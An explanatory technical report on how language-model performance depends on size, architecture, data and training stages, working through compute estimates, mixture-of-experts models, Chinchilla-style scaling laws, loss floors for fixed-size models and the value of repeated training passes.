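# Whether a fixed language-model architecture keeps improving, and why model generations arrive in jumps

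## Architecture, size, data and training stages

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training the network on very large collections of text. The model's size is the number of parameters it has. Its architecture is the kinds of layers in the network and how they connect.

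A team that has a model with 8 billion parameters and a budget for one more training run can train the same model for longer, train a larger one, or redesign the network. Published scores give a rough idea of how much each choice helps. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives results for several sizes of Alibaba Cloud's Qwen models, all trained on the same 36 trillion tokens (fragments of text). On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 56.7 and the 14-billion-parameter model scores 61.0. A model with a different design, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them at a time, scores 61.5.

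The effect of longer training is harder to estimate. Qwen2.5-7B, the nearest model in the previous series, was trained on about half as many tokens and scored 45.0, almost 12 points lower. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra tokens, because the Qwen developers also added more languages and more machine-written text, adjusted the attention layers and made the newer model slightly bigger.

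### Tokens, loss and compute

A program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Qwen's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 151,669 of them. During training the model gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the loss measures how badly it did on the one that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability p, the loss is −ln p, in units called nats. A probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 2.08 nats and a probability of 1/4 gives 1.39, so lower is better. Over a text of T tokens the loss is the average:

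loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Instead of loss, researchers often quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.08 corresponds to a perplexity of 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that such figures depend on how the tokenizer cuts the text, so comparing two models with different tokenizers requires a common unit such as bits per byte.

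One full pass over the training data is an epoch. The cost of training depends on the number of tokens the model processes, whether they are new or repeated, and on the number of parameters. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, a short formula covers most of it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) introduced this count, and developers still use it, but it is rough. A fuller count for Meta's Llama 2 models, in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024), was 12% to 20% higher.

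For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the formula gives 6 × 8 billion × 36 trillion, or about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. The 14-billion model took about 3.0 × 10^24, which is 1.75 times as much, and scored 4.3 points higher on MMLU-Pro. With the same compute, the 8-billion model could have trained on 63 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion. The team's question then becomes whether those extra 27 trillion tokens would also have raised its score by 4 points, which could be tested, at least in principle.

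There is some reason to doubt this. The 8-billion-parameter model had already seen 4,500 tokens per parameter. Research in 2022 found that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. By that rule, the same 1.7 × 10^24 operations would have gone to a model with 120 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. Developers deliberately train smaller models on more data, a practice known as overtraining, because smaller models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts recent production models at hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter. So a team that asks how much longer it can usefully train an 8-billion-parameter model has usually already trained it well past 20 tokens per parameter.

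### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

The formula needs care with newer designs. A dense model uses every parameter for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain parallel sub-networks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and the router picks 8 per layer. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that the model has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for any one token.

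Training compute scales with the number of active parameters, so *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training, uses that number in its formula. The formula gives about 7 × 10^23 operations for Qwen3-30B-A3B. That is less than half the compute of the 8-billion dense model and under a quarter of that of the 14-billion one, whose performance it matches. The redesign is clearly the most efficient of the three on training compute alone.

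The computer that runs Qwen3-30B-A3B has to hold all 30 billion parameters in memory. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran this mixture-of-experts model and the dense Qwen3-4B on the same serving software. The mixture-of-experts model took about 70 gigabytes of memory, against 17 for the dense model, and produced 4,618 tokens per second, against 12,767. It got three more answers right on 256 school-level maths problems. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design, but it does show that calling Qwen3-30B-A3B either "a 3-billion model" or "a 30-billion model" is misleading.

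The best active share is unsettled. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) found the best results near 20% in models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, with total size and training compute held fixed. Released models are much sparser. The active share is about 11% in Qwen3-30B-A3B and, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), 4.3% in the later Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. These figures need not conflict with the 20% result, since a developer with spare memory can increase total size.

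Smaller redesigns save less compute. *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) modified the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, by adding an operation that mixes neighbouring tokens. The unmodified transformer needed about 1.33 times as much compute to perform equally well. This factor is called a compute-equivalent gain, and it expresses the benefit of a design change as the increase in compute that would give the same improvement.

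### What a training run fixes

Once training begins, the team generally can't change the model's architecture, size or tokenizer without starting again, because the parameters only work with a particular arrangement of layers and a particular vocabulary. The team can still add data, repeat data, switch to better data, and train the model on tasks instead of plain text. It can also let the finished model use more compute on each answer, usually by writing out its working first. Qwen3 lets users cap that working with a "thinking budget", and its scores rise as the cap is raised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this use of extra compute as widespread among developers.

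A model's architecture can change after training begins. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that developers sometimes change it partway through training to make the model run faster. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) describes cutting Qwen3-30B-A3B down to a dense model of 3.3 billion parameters that learns from the original. It seems fairer to count the smaller model as a new one that inherits from the old.

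### The training stages

Training proceeds in stages, each starting from the parameters the previous stage produced. The Olmo 3 family shows this sequence unusually well because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its data and intermediate models as well as the finished ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two dense models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the compute. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text, predicting each token from the ones before it.

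Mid-training follows, with the same next-token task on a smaller, selected body of text. For Olmo 3 this was 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and questions with answers. Although these were under 2% of the training tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model's combined maths score rose from 23.5 to 59.8. Its score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, rose only from 62.3 to 66.9. Before its own mid-training, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 in maths and 71.7 on MMLU. Mid-training therefore took the smaller model past one with over four times as many parameters in maths, but not on MMLU. Part of the maths gain probably reflects practice on material that resembles the tests, since the developers chose the data to improve the abilities being tested.

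A final stage of 50 billion tokens (100 billion for the larger model) trained the models to handle long documents, but the 7-billion-parameter model's maths score fell back to 54.4.

The result is the base model. Post-training turns it into something people can use, and for Olmo 3 it had three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Reinforcement learning takes more computation per token than pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts it at roughly 10 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for pretraining. Writing the attempt takes 2, computing its probability under a reference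 model takes another 2, and the usual training step takes 6.

Developers name the training stages differently and divide the data among them in different proportions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition, and the Qwen developers count an equivalent stage of about 5 trillion tokens as part of pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 3.2 trillion tokens of mid-training for SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, compared with 8 trillion of pretraining. Mid-training makes up a tiny share of Olmo 3's training tokens.

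Product names don't clearly distinguish generations from updates, but the training stages can be used to define both. In this report, a generation is a set of releases that share one pretraining run or one pretraining design, and an update is a later release that reuses the base model of its generation. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B is an update. Its developers continued the reinforcement learning run behind Olmo 3 Think from 750 steps to 2,300, which raised the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 72.5 to 78.1. The continuation took 21 days on 224 processors, about 12% of the processor time used for pretraining. Qwen3.5 belongs to a new generation, despite its name, because it has a new pretraining design. Its largest mixture-of-experts model has 512 experts per layer, compared with 128 in Qwen3's models.

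### Five things called a ceiling

People who say that a model has hit its ceiling may mean any of five things.

- The size-limited loss floor is the loss that a model of given architecture and size would approach with unlimited fresh data, and researchers estimate it with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs. An 8-billion model with an endless supply of new text would, on this view, level off at a higher loss than a 14-billion model of the same design.
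- Exhausted data means that the team has run out of suitable text it has not yet used. Olmo 3's pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens, and a longer run needs either more text or a second epoch.
- A plateau in training is a stretch in which further tokens of the same kind, under the same settings, barely improve the model. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different developers hint at one, with MMLU scores of 59.8 after 4 trillion tokens, 58.5 after 11 trillion and 58.3 after 12 trillion, although their data and designs differ.
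- An architectural limit is something that the network cannot compute or store at any setting of its parameters, a matter that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, separates from what training manages to find. In three out of four Olmo 3 layers a token can draw only on a window of 4,096 tokens, and no amount of training lets such a layer look further back directly.
- A benchmark's maximum score is a property of the test. Through post-training, Olmo's 32-billion model moved only from 95.6 to 96.2 on a test called MATH, while its score on the harder AIME 2025 rose from 66.2 to 78.1.

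Two 8B models whose scores had plateaued near 58 later improved without gaining parameters, so their size had not been the limit. Marin 8B, from a project at Stanford, scored 58.5 after 11 trillion tokens and 67.8 after a later training phase of another 1.3 trillion. Apertus 8B scored 58.3 after 12 trillion tokens and 65.0 after 15 trillion. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) attributes gains of this sort to better data and a changed training schedule, which counter the diminishing returns from noisy text.

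## The lowest loss a model of fixed size can reach

Researchers usually estimate a model's limit from its loss, using a scaling law, because benchmark scores can level off well before the model reaches that limit. The best-known scaling law, Chinchilla, gives a definite floor for the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model, but equally reasonable fits of the formula give different estimates of how far above that floor the model remains after a long training run.

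### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They wanted to know how best to split a fixed compute budget between model size and data. One of their three methods was to fit a single formula to the final loss of every run:

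L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The other five letters are fitted constants, with published values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The name comes from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test its conclusions.

Each term stands for a different source of error. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal predictor that used the true probabilities of the text, because a writer might put either "big" or "large" next. With E at 1.69, that predictor's perplexity would be about 5.4. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, since even the best setting of those parameters predicts less well than the ideal. B/D^β is the loss added by limited training on a limited sample of text. The formula assumes that each token is used only once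 in training, so repeated data needs separate treatment.

To find the floor, hold N fixed and let D grow. Because β is positive, D^β grows without limit and B/D^β shrinks towards zero. The other two terms don't contain D, so they stay where they are:

size-limited loss floor = E + A/N^α

The lowest loss a model of finite size can reach is higher than E, but it falls toward E as the model gets bigger. With the published constants, it is 1.86 for 8 billion parameters and 1.77 for 70 billion. Only an infinitely large model would reach E itself, which is 1.69 and is the same for every model that uses the same text and tokenizer.

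D in this formula is the planned length of a whole run. During training, developers lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, and they normally time the decrease to end when the data runs out. Hoffmann and colleagues found that models did noticeably worse when the decrease was timed for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one. A model halfway through a long run therefore has a higher loss than the formula gives for the tokens it has seen so far, and its training curve is a poor guide to the lowest loss it can reach.

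### An 8-billion-parameter model

For a model with N = 8 billion parameters, the size term, A/N^α, is 0.175, and adding E gives a floor of 1.86. At 160 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, the data term adds 0.299, for a loss of 2.16. At 15 trillion tokens, the length of the Apertus run, the data term falls to 0.084 and the loss to 1.95. Training on 94 times as much data therefore closes about 72% of the gap between the loss at 160 billion tokens and the floor.

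More fresh text could lower the loss by at most the remaining 0.084 nats. That full reduction would lower the model's perplexity by about 8%.

Suppose a developer now has twice the compute. Doubling the data to 30 trillion tokens multiplies the data term by 2^−0.28, or 0.82, and lowers the loss by 0.015. Doubling the model to 16 billion parameters and keeping the data at 15 trillion tokens takes the same compute under the C ≈ 6ND rule. It multiplies the size term by 2^−0.34, or 0.79, and lowers the loss by 0.037, about two and a half times as much.

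By the same calculation, moving from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 14-billion one at 36 trillion tokens should lower the loss by about 0.030. Using the same extra compute to train the 8-billion model on 27 trillion more tokens should lower it by about 0.010. Loss differences don't convert directly into MMLU-Pro points, and Qwen's data and design differ from DeepMind's, but these estimates make it unlikely that longer training would have matched the larger model's 4-point gain.

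All of this extrapolates the formula far beyond the data used to fit it. The longest training runs in that data had 500 billion tokens, and 15 trillion is 30 times that.

### How much the answer depends on the fit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They recovered the results of 245 runs from a published chart, using the position and colour of each point, and set aside five outliers. The same formula then came out with different constants:

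L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They traced the difference to two problems. The original team had averaged its fitting errors instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early, and one of the team's lead authors confirmed this. The team had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens because D is so large.

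*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives another set of constants for DeepMind's runs on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. The table applies each set to an 8-billion-parameter model. The C4 losses are measured on different text, so only the last three columns of that row are comparable with the other rows.

| Constants | Loss at 160 billion tokens | Loss at 15 trillion | Floor | Left to gain at 15 trillion | Gain from doubling data | Gain from doubling size |
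|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 2.16 | 1.95 | 1.86 | 0.084 | 0.015 | 0.037 |
| 2022, unrounded | 2.14 | 1.94 | 1.87 | 0.072 | 0.013 | 0.037 |
| 2024 refit | 2.16 | 2.02 | 1.99 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.037 |
| 2023 fit to C4 | 2.20 | 2.07 | 2.04 | 0.034 | 0.007 | 0.036 |

The fits give similar estimates of the gain from a larger model, but their estimates of what the smaller model would still gain from more data differ by more than a factor of two. The printed 2022 constants imply that an 8-billion-parameter model with unlimited data would match the loss of a 55-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. With the 2024 constants, it would match only a 14-billion-parameter model. This difference matters to a developer choosing between a longer training run and a larger model.

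The original runs don't separate the 2022 and 2024 curves very well. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the unrounded 2022 curve and the 2024 curve stay within about 0.04 nats of each other from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, yet their floors are 0.12 nats apart. Over a limited range, a curve with a low E and a small β, which falls slowly for a very long time, can look much like one with a higher E and a larger β, which falls faster and flattens sooner. The 2024 constants fit the recovered data significantly better, so they deserve more weight, but Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 on E alone, which is about as large as the entire gain their constants leave after 15 trillion tokens.

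The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter is on firmer ground. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the derivation, which substitutes D = C/(6N) into the formula and looks for the N with the lowest loss. The condition for the minimum is:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on how fast the two terms fall and not on E, because adding a constant to the loss doesn't move its minimum. The 2024 constants imply a ratio of around 20, in line with DeepMind's other two methods, whereas the 2022 constants imply about 70. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens, the 2024 constants make the two sides of the condition nearly equal (0.060 and 0.061). At 15 trillion tokens, the left side is five times the right.

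Better curve-fitting software would remove only part of the uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula to four published sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla runs, in roughly the standard way. They then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and extended every curve to 300 times the compute of the largest run. For the same target loss, the most pessimistic curve implied 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic, depending on the set. Some of this spread reflects poor optimisation, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But on artificial data, two fits that were both within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75 in the compute they implied.

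These tests kept to 20 tokens per parameter, so they don't measure uncertainty about the floor of one fixed model. They do show that a close fit doesn't guarantee accurate predictions outside the range of the data. Similarly, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions got worse as the compute gap widened between the runs used to fit it and those held out for testing.

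### Training far past 20 tokens per parameter

None of this means that loss becomes erratic in overtrained models. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested the point directly. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets, using between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. They rewrote the Chinchilla law in terms of compute C and the number of tokens per parameter M:

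L(C, M) = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η

This version assumes that α and β are equal, and that η is half their common value. If M stays fixed as compute grows, the loss above E should fall as a power of compute, with the same exponent for every M. On a log-log plot, more overtraining should only shift the line upwards. The team's smaller models behaved this way between 20 and 640 tokens per parameter.

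The team then fitted the formula to five small runs, only one of which was heavily overtrained. It used the fit to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 tokens per parameter. The prediction was within 0.7% of the actual loss, although the large run took 300 times as much compute as the small ones. The models no longer followed the trend at 5 tokens per parameter, so the formula failed first for models trained on too little data.

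This is good evidence that a developer can plan an overtrained run from experiments that use little compute, but weaker evidence about the floor. On a loss of 2 to 3 nats, an error of 0.7% is 0.014 to 0.021 nats, a large part of the 0.03 nats that separate an 8-billion-parameter model from its floor after 15 trillion tokens, according to the 2024 constants. That model would also have seen 1,875 tokens per parameter, nearly three times as many as the most overtrained model in the study. When M stays fixed, the model grows along with its data, so the loss approaches E. For a model of fixed size, M and C rise in proportion, so a × M^η × C^−η stays constant and the formula has the same floor as before.

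### When size and data interact

The Chinchilla law has separate, additive terms for model size and data, so a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount in a model of any size. With the constants printed in 2022, going from 15 trillion to 30 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.015 for both a model with 100 million parameters and one with a trillion. That is hard to believe, since a very small model presumably has less capacity to use the extra text. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed this independence, expecting the data term to follow the convergence rate of the training method, which in theory doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

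In the Meta paper *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues checked the assumption against real runs. They used the mixed derivative, ∂²L/∂N∂D, which measures how the effect of more data changes as the model grows. This derivative is zero in any formula of the form f(N) + g(D) + E. To estimate it without assuming a scaling law, they fitted a small curved surface to the losses around each run. Their estimates were nonzero everywhere on the grid and mostly negative, which means that larger models generally gained more from extra data.

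The Skaling law allows for this by adding one constant, a coupling exponent k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, the formula is the Chinchilla law. The 2020 paper that introduced the 6ND count also used an outer exponent, but it tied that exponent to the others, whereas k is a free parameter here. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on the two main sets of runs.

When the exponent k is below 1, the same increase in data lowers a larger model's loss more than a smaller model's. Suppose k is ½, so that the formula takes a square root, and more data cuts the data term from 1 to 0.5. For a small model with a size term of 3, the loss above E falls from √4 to √3.5, a drop of 0.13. For a larger model with a size term of 1, it falls from √2 to √1.5, a drop of 0.19. In the additive formula, both losses would fall by 0.5.

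This is why the additive form is inaccurate when size and data are far out of balance. It uses one average value for extra data, whatever the model's size. That average is too high for small models trained on a lot of text, so the formula underestimates their loss. For large models with as much text, the average is too low. The errors are small in the middle of the range and grow as both size and data approach their extremes.

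Videau and colleagues compared the laws on two grids of runs. Farseer, a published collection, has 404 runs with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and 1 billion to 512 billion tokens. Their own SK-Grid has 134 runs with up to 4.9 billion parameters and up to 316 billion tokens. They held back the largest models, the longest runs and a few runs beyond the grid in both directions, then fitted each law to the rest. The table gives the average percentage error in the predicted loss.

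| Runs held back | Farseer, Chinchilla law | Farseer, Skaling law | SK-Grid, Chinchilla law | SK-Grid, Skaling law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest runs | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Largest models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Beyond both | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

The Skaling law was more accurate in every row, though on Farseer its advantage nearly disappeared for runs beyond both limits. The tests beyond both limits included only seven runs for Farseer and three for SK-Grid. The Skaling law cut the error by more than half on the longest runs, which matter most for a model of fixed size. An error of 2% on a loss of 2 nats is 0.04 nats, so the Chinchilla law's typical error on such runs can be larger than the entire remaining gain it predicts.

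On the recovered Chinchilla runs, k was about 0.77, much closer to the additive case, and the new law did slightly better on longer runs but slightly worse on larger models. The Meta team suggests that training recipes explain part of the difference, because poorly chosen learning rates could hide some of the interaction.

In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) independently tested both laws for OpenEuroLLM, a European project developing open language models. They trained models with 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, and tried a range of learning rates and batch sizes so that poor settings wouldn't distort the comparison. They fitted the laws to the smaller models and used them to predict the loss of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The typical error was 0.0174 nats for the Chinchilla law and 0.0056 for the Skaling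 law. They estimated k at 0.41, which is within Meta's range even though the data and models were different.

Two groups have now found that the coupled formula predicts better, and that makes the interaction between size and data fairly convincing. The new formula also has a size-limited floor, at (A/N^α)^k + E. Close to the floor, the distance left to go is approximately:

k × (A/N^α)^(k−1) × B/D^β

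The last factor is the old data term, so it shrinks at the same kind of rate as before. The middle factor, which is new, is smaller for small models because k is below 1, so small models have less to gain from very long runs than larger models do.

The new formula makes the floor harder to determine. When Videau and colleagues switched from the additive law to the coupled one, their estimate of E fell from 1.75 to 1.14 on SK-Grid and from 0.45 to 0.03 on Farseer. A smaller k makes the curve flatten more gradually, and the fit can compensate with a lower E. None of their runs was long enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is permanent. They therefore don't conclude that a large enough model could predict Farseer's text almost perfectly. The OpenEuroLLM fit shows the same shift, from 1.42 to 1.03.

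Estimates of E vary even within the additive law. The original estimate was 1.69. Besiroglu and colleagues got 1.82 from the recovered Chinchilla runs, and the Meta team got 1.91 from the same data after holding out the largest models and longest runs. It seems safest to treat E as a constant that helps the formula fit, not as a measurement of the entropy of text.

### Whether a floor means that improvement stops

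A network with a given design and number of parameters can represent only some predictors, and no training can take its loss on a body of text below that of the best one it can represent. Every model of fixed size therefore has a floor, whether or not any scaling law holds. People sometimes argue from this that such a model must stop improving.

A fixed-size model's loss can keep falling forever without passing a lower limit. In both the Chinchilla and Skaling formulas, more fresh data always lowers the loss. With the Chinchilla constants printed in 2022, successive doublings from 15 trillion tokens lower the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.015, 0.012, 0.010 and 0.008 nats. With further doublings, the total reduction approaches but never exceeds 0.084 nats.

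The loss can fall only a limited amount further, and each further reduction of the same size takes more data. Halving the distance to the floor takes about 12 times as much data with the 2022 constants, or 180 trillion tokens for the model that has already seen 15 trillion. With the 2024 constants, it takes between 6 and 7 times as much, or 100 trillion. Most developers would stop well before that and train a larger model. That decision depends on cost, and it could change if fresh data became cheap or larger models became very expensive to run.

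The argument also applies only while the text, the architecture and the training method stay the same. Marin 8B's late improvement came with a change of data, so it doesn't show that the model went below a floor. A better architecture can lower the size term without adding parameters. The training method matters because researchers can only fit the losses their own runs reached. If a better method found better values for the same parameters, the fitted floor would be too high.

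A small remaining gain in loss also doesn't necessarily mean a small gain on a test. Gadre and colleagues could predict a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error over 17 tasks from its loss to within 0.05%, but their predictions for four individual tasks were off by between 5% and 26%. A model near its lowest reachable loss could still improve noticeably on a particular task, or not improve at all.

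The floor is an extrapolation, because no run in these studies reached it. It would also be hard to recognise, since a loss that has almost stopped falling looks much like one that has stopped. OpenEuroLLM's smallest model may come closest. It has 48 million parameters, so a run of 300 billion tokens gave it about 6,300 tokens per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model would need 50 trillion tokens to match that ratio. Ajroldi and colleagues report that the small model's average error on a set of benchmarks levelled off quickly, which they attribute to its limited capacity. Larger models in the same study kept improving with more compute. However, the formula the team fitted to the loss implies that even the smallest model's loss was still falling very slowly at the end of its run.

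## Training several times on the same data

A model needs fresh text to keep approaching the lowest loss its size allows. When developers run out, they can train it on the same text again. A few extra passes often work almost as well as new text, but the number of useful passes varies widely between model designs and training settings.

Unique data, U, is the number of tokens in the training set, counting repeated text only once. A model that makes R passes over the set processes U × R tokens, and everything after the first pass is repeated data. Effective data, D_eff, is the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss in a single pass. Four passes over 100 billion tokens process 400 billion tokens, but the effective data is normally less than that.

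### What another pass is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. They assumed that a token loses the same fraction of its remaining value with every repeat, which leads to this formula:

D_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − exp(−(R − 1)/R*))]

The fitted constant R* determines how quickly repeated data loses value. When R is much smaller than R*, D_eff stays close to U × R. The team replaced D with D_eff in the Chinchilla law. They adjusted N in a similar way, because a model that is far too large for its data gains less from each extra parameter.

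The team estimated R* at about 15. With that value, the second pass is worth 0.97 of a pass over fresh text, the fourth 0.85 and the twentieth 0.29. Four passes together are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text, and 20 are worth 11.8.

A direct comparison supports the figure for four passes. The team trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for four passes over 44 billion tokens, and the same model for one pass over 178 billion. The repeated run ended with a validation loss (the loss on text held out of training) only 0.5% higher. This result led to the common rule of thumb that training for up to four passes over the same data works almost as well as training on new data.

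### A limit that comes from the data

As R grows, the exponential shrinks to zero and D_eff approaches U × (1 + R*). With R* at 15, training repeatedly on a text is never worth more than training once on 16 times as much fresh text. This limit depends on the data, so it is separate from the size-limited floor.

With the 2024 constants, the Chinchilla law predicts that an 8-billion-parameter model with 200 billion unique tokens will have a loss of 2.14 nats after one pass and 2.09 after four. Further passes can lower the loss to 2.05 at best. Only new text can bring it closer to 1.99, the floor for a model of this size, and going below that requires a larger or better model. These figures are only an illustration, because the constants and R* come from different sets of runs.

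The formula also leaves out overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training text that don't carry over to other text, and its validation loss starts to rise. In the formula, extra passes eventually stop helping but never do harm. Some of the 2023 runs did overfit, including models trained for 44 epochs, and the team removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting the formula.

### Overfitting and how to delay it

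Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss can go when text is scarce and compute is unlimited. Using 200 million tokens of web text, they first tried the standard approach of adding epochs and parameters, but both eventually raised the loss. Even with the learning rate and number of epochs tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

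The remedy was stronger regularisation, the general name for methods that discourage overfitting. Weight decay, the usual one, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Developers commonly set it to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that the best value was 0.8 for their smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, which trained best with 8 epochs. The loss then fell with every increase in size, following this curve, with N in billions:

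L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) supports the result on weight decay. It reports separate tuning for 20 combinations of model size and amount of unique data, and the best weight decay was consistently much higher than 0.1.

Kim and colleagues treated compute as unlimited, so they compared recipes by their asymptotes, the loss each would approach as compute grew. The regularised recipe approaches 3.43. The standard recipe has no asymptote because its loss eventually starts to rise, so they used its lowest loss, 3.75.

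They also tried ensembles, which average the predictions of models trained from different random starting points. As they added more 300-million-parameter models, the loss approached 3.34, or 3.27 when each model trained for longer with less weight decay. Increasing both the number of models and their size lowered the limit to 3.17. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much unique text to match that.

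The 5.17 figure depends on several extrapolations. The team extended curves fitted to results from ensembles of up to five models, then fitted another curve to the four resulting limits. The best ensemble it trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, gave the same benefit as 3.75 times as much data, which is still a large gain. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but the team kept 83% of the benefit by training a single 300-million-parameter model on text generated by eight models of that size.

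The team also found some evidence at a more practical scale by continuing to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained this way averaged 40.6% on three maths benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens of the same material with the original settings. Repeated passes and smaller batches helped here too, but stronger weight decay didn't.

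### When another pass does harm

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, built overfitting into the scaling law itself. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × R)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

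The data term counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh. The last term is a penalty for overfitting, which grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. P is a fitted constant. More passes lower the data term by less and less while the penalty keeps growing, so there is a best number of passes:

R_best = [β × B × U^(1−β)/(P × N)]^(1/(1+β))

With β at 0.37, doubling the size of the model cuts the best number of passes by about 40%. In the most detailed version of the law, which uses four fitted constants for the penalty, the penalty grows faster than linearly with the number of repeats.

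To test the law, the team fixed the data and compute, then trained the model that each of three laws predicted would be best. The table gives the results for 500 million unique tokens. "Chinchilla" means the original law with repeated tokens counted as new.

| Compute (operations) | Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
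| 1 × 10^19 | 2023 effective-data law | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| 1 × 10^19 | 2026 penalty law | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 2 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 2 × 10^19 | 2023 effective-data law | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| 2 × 10^19 | 2026 penalty law | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

When either of the older laws was used to choose the training run, doubling the compute produced a worse model. This is stronger evidence than a close fit to existing runs, because the laws were used to pick a good run in advance.

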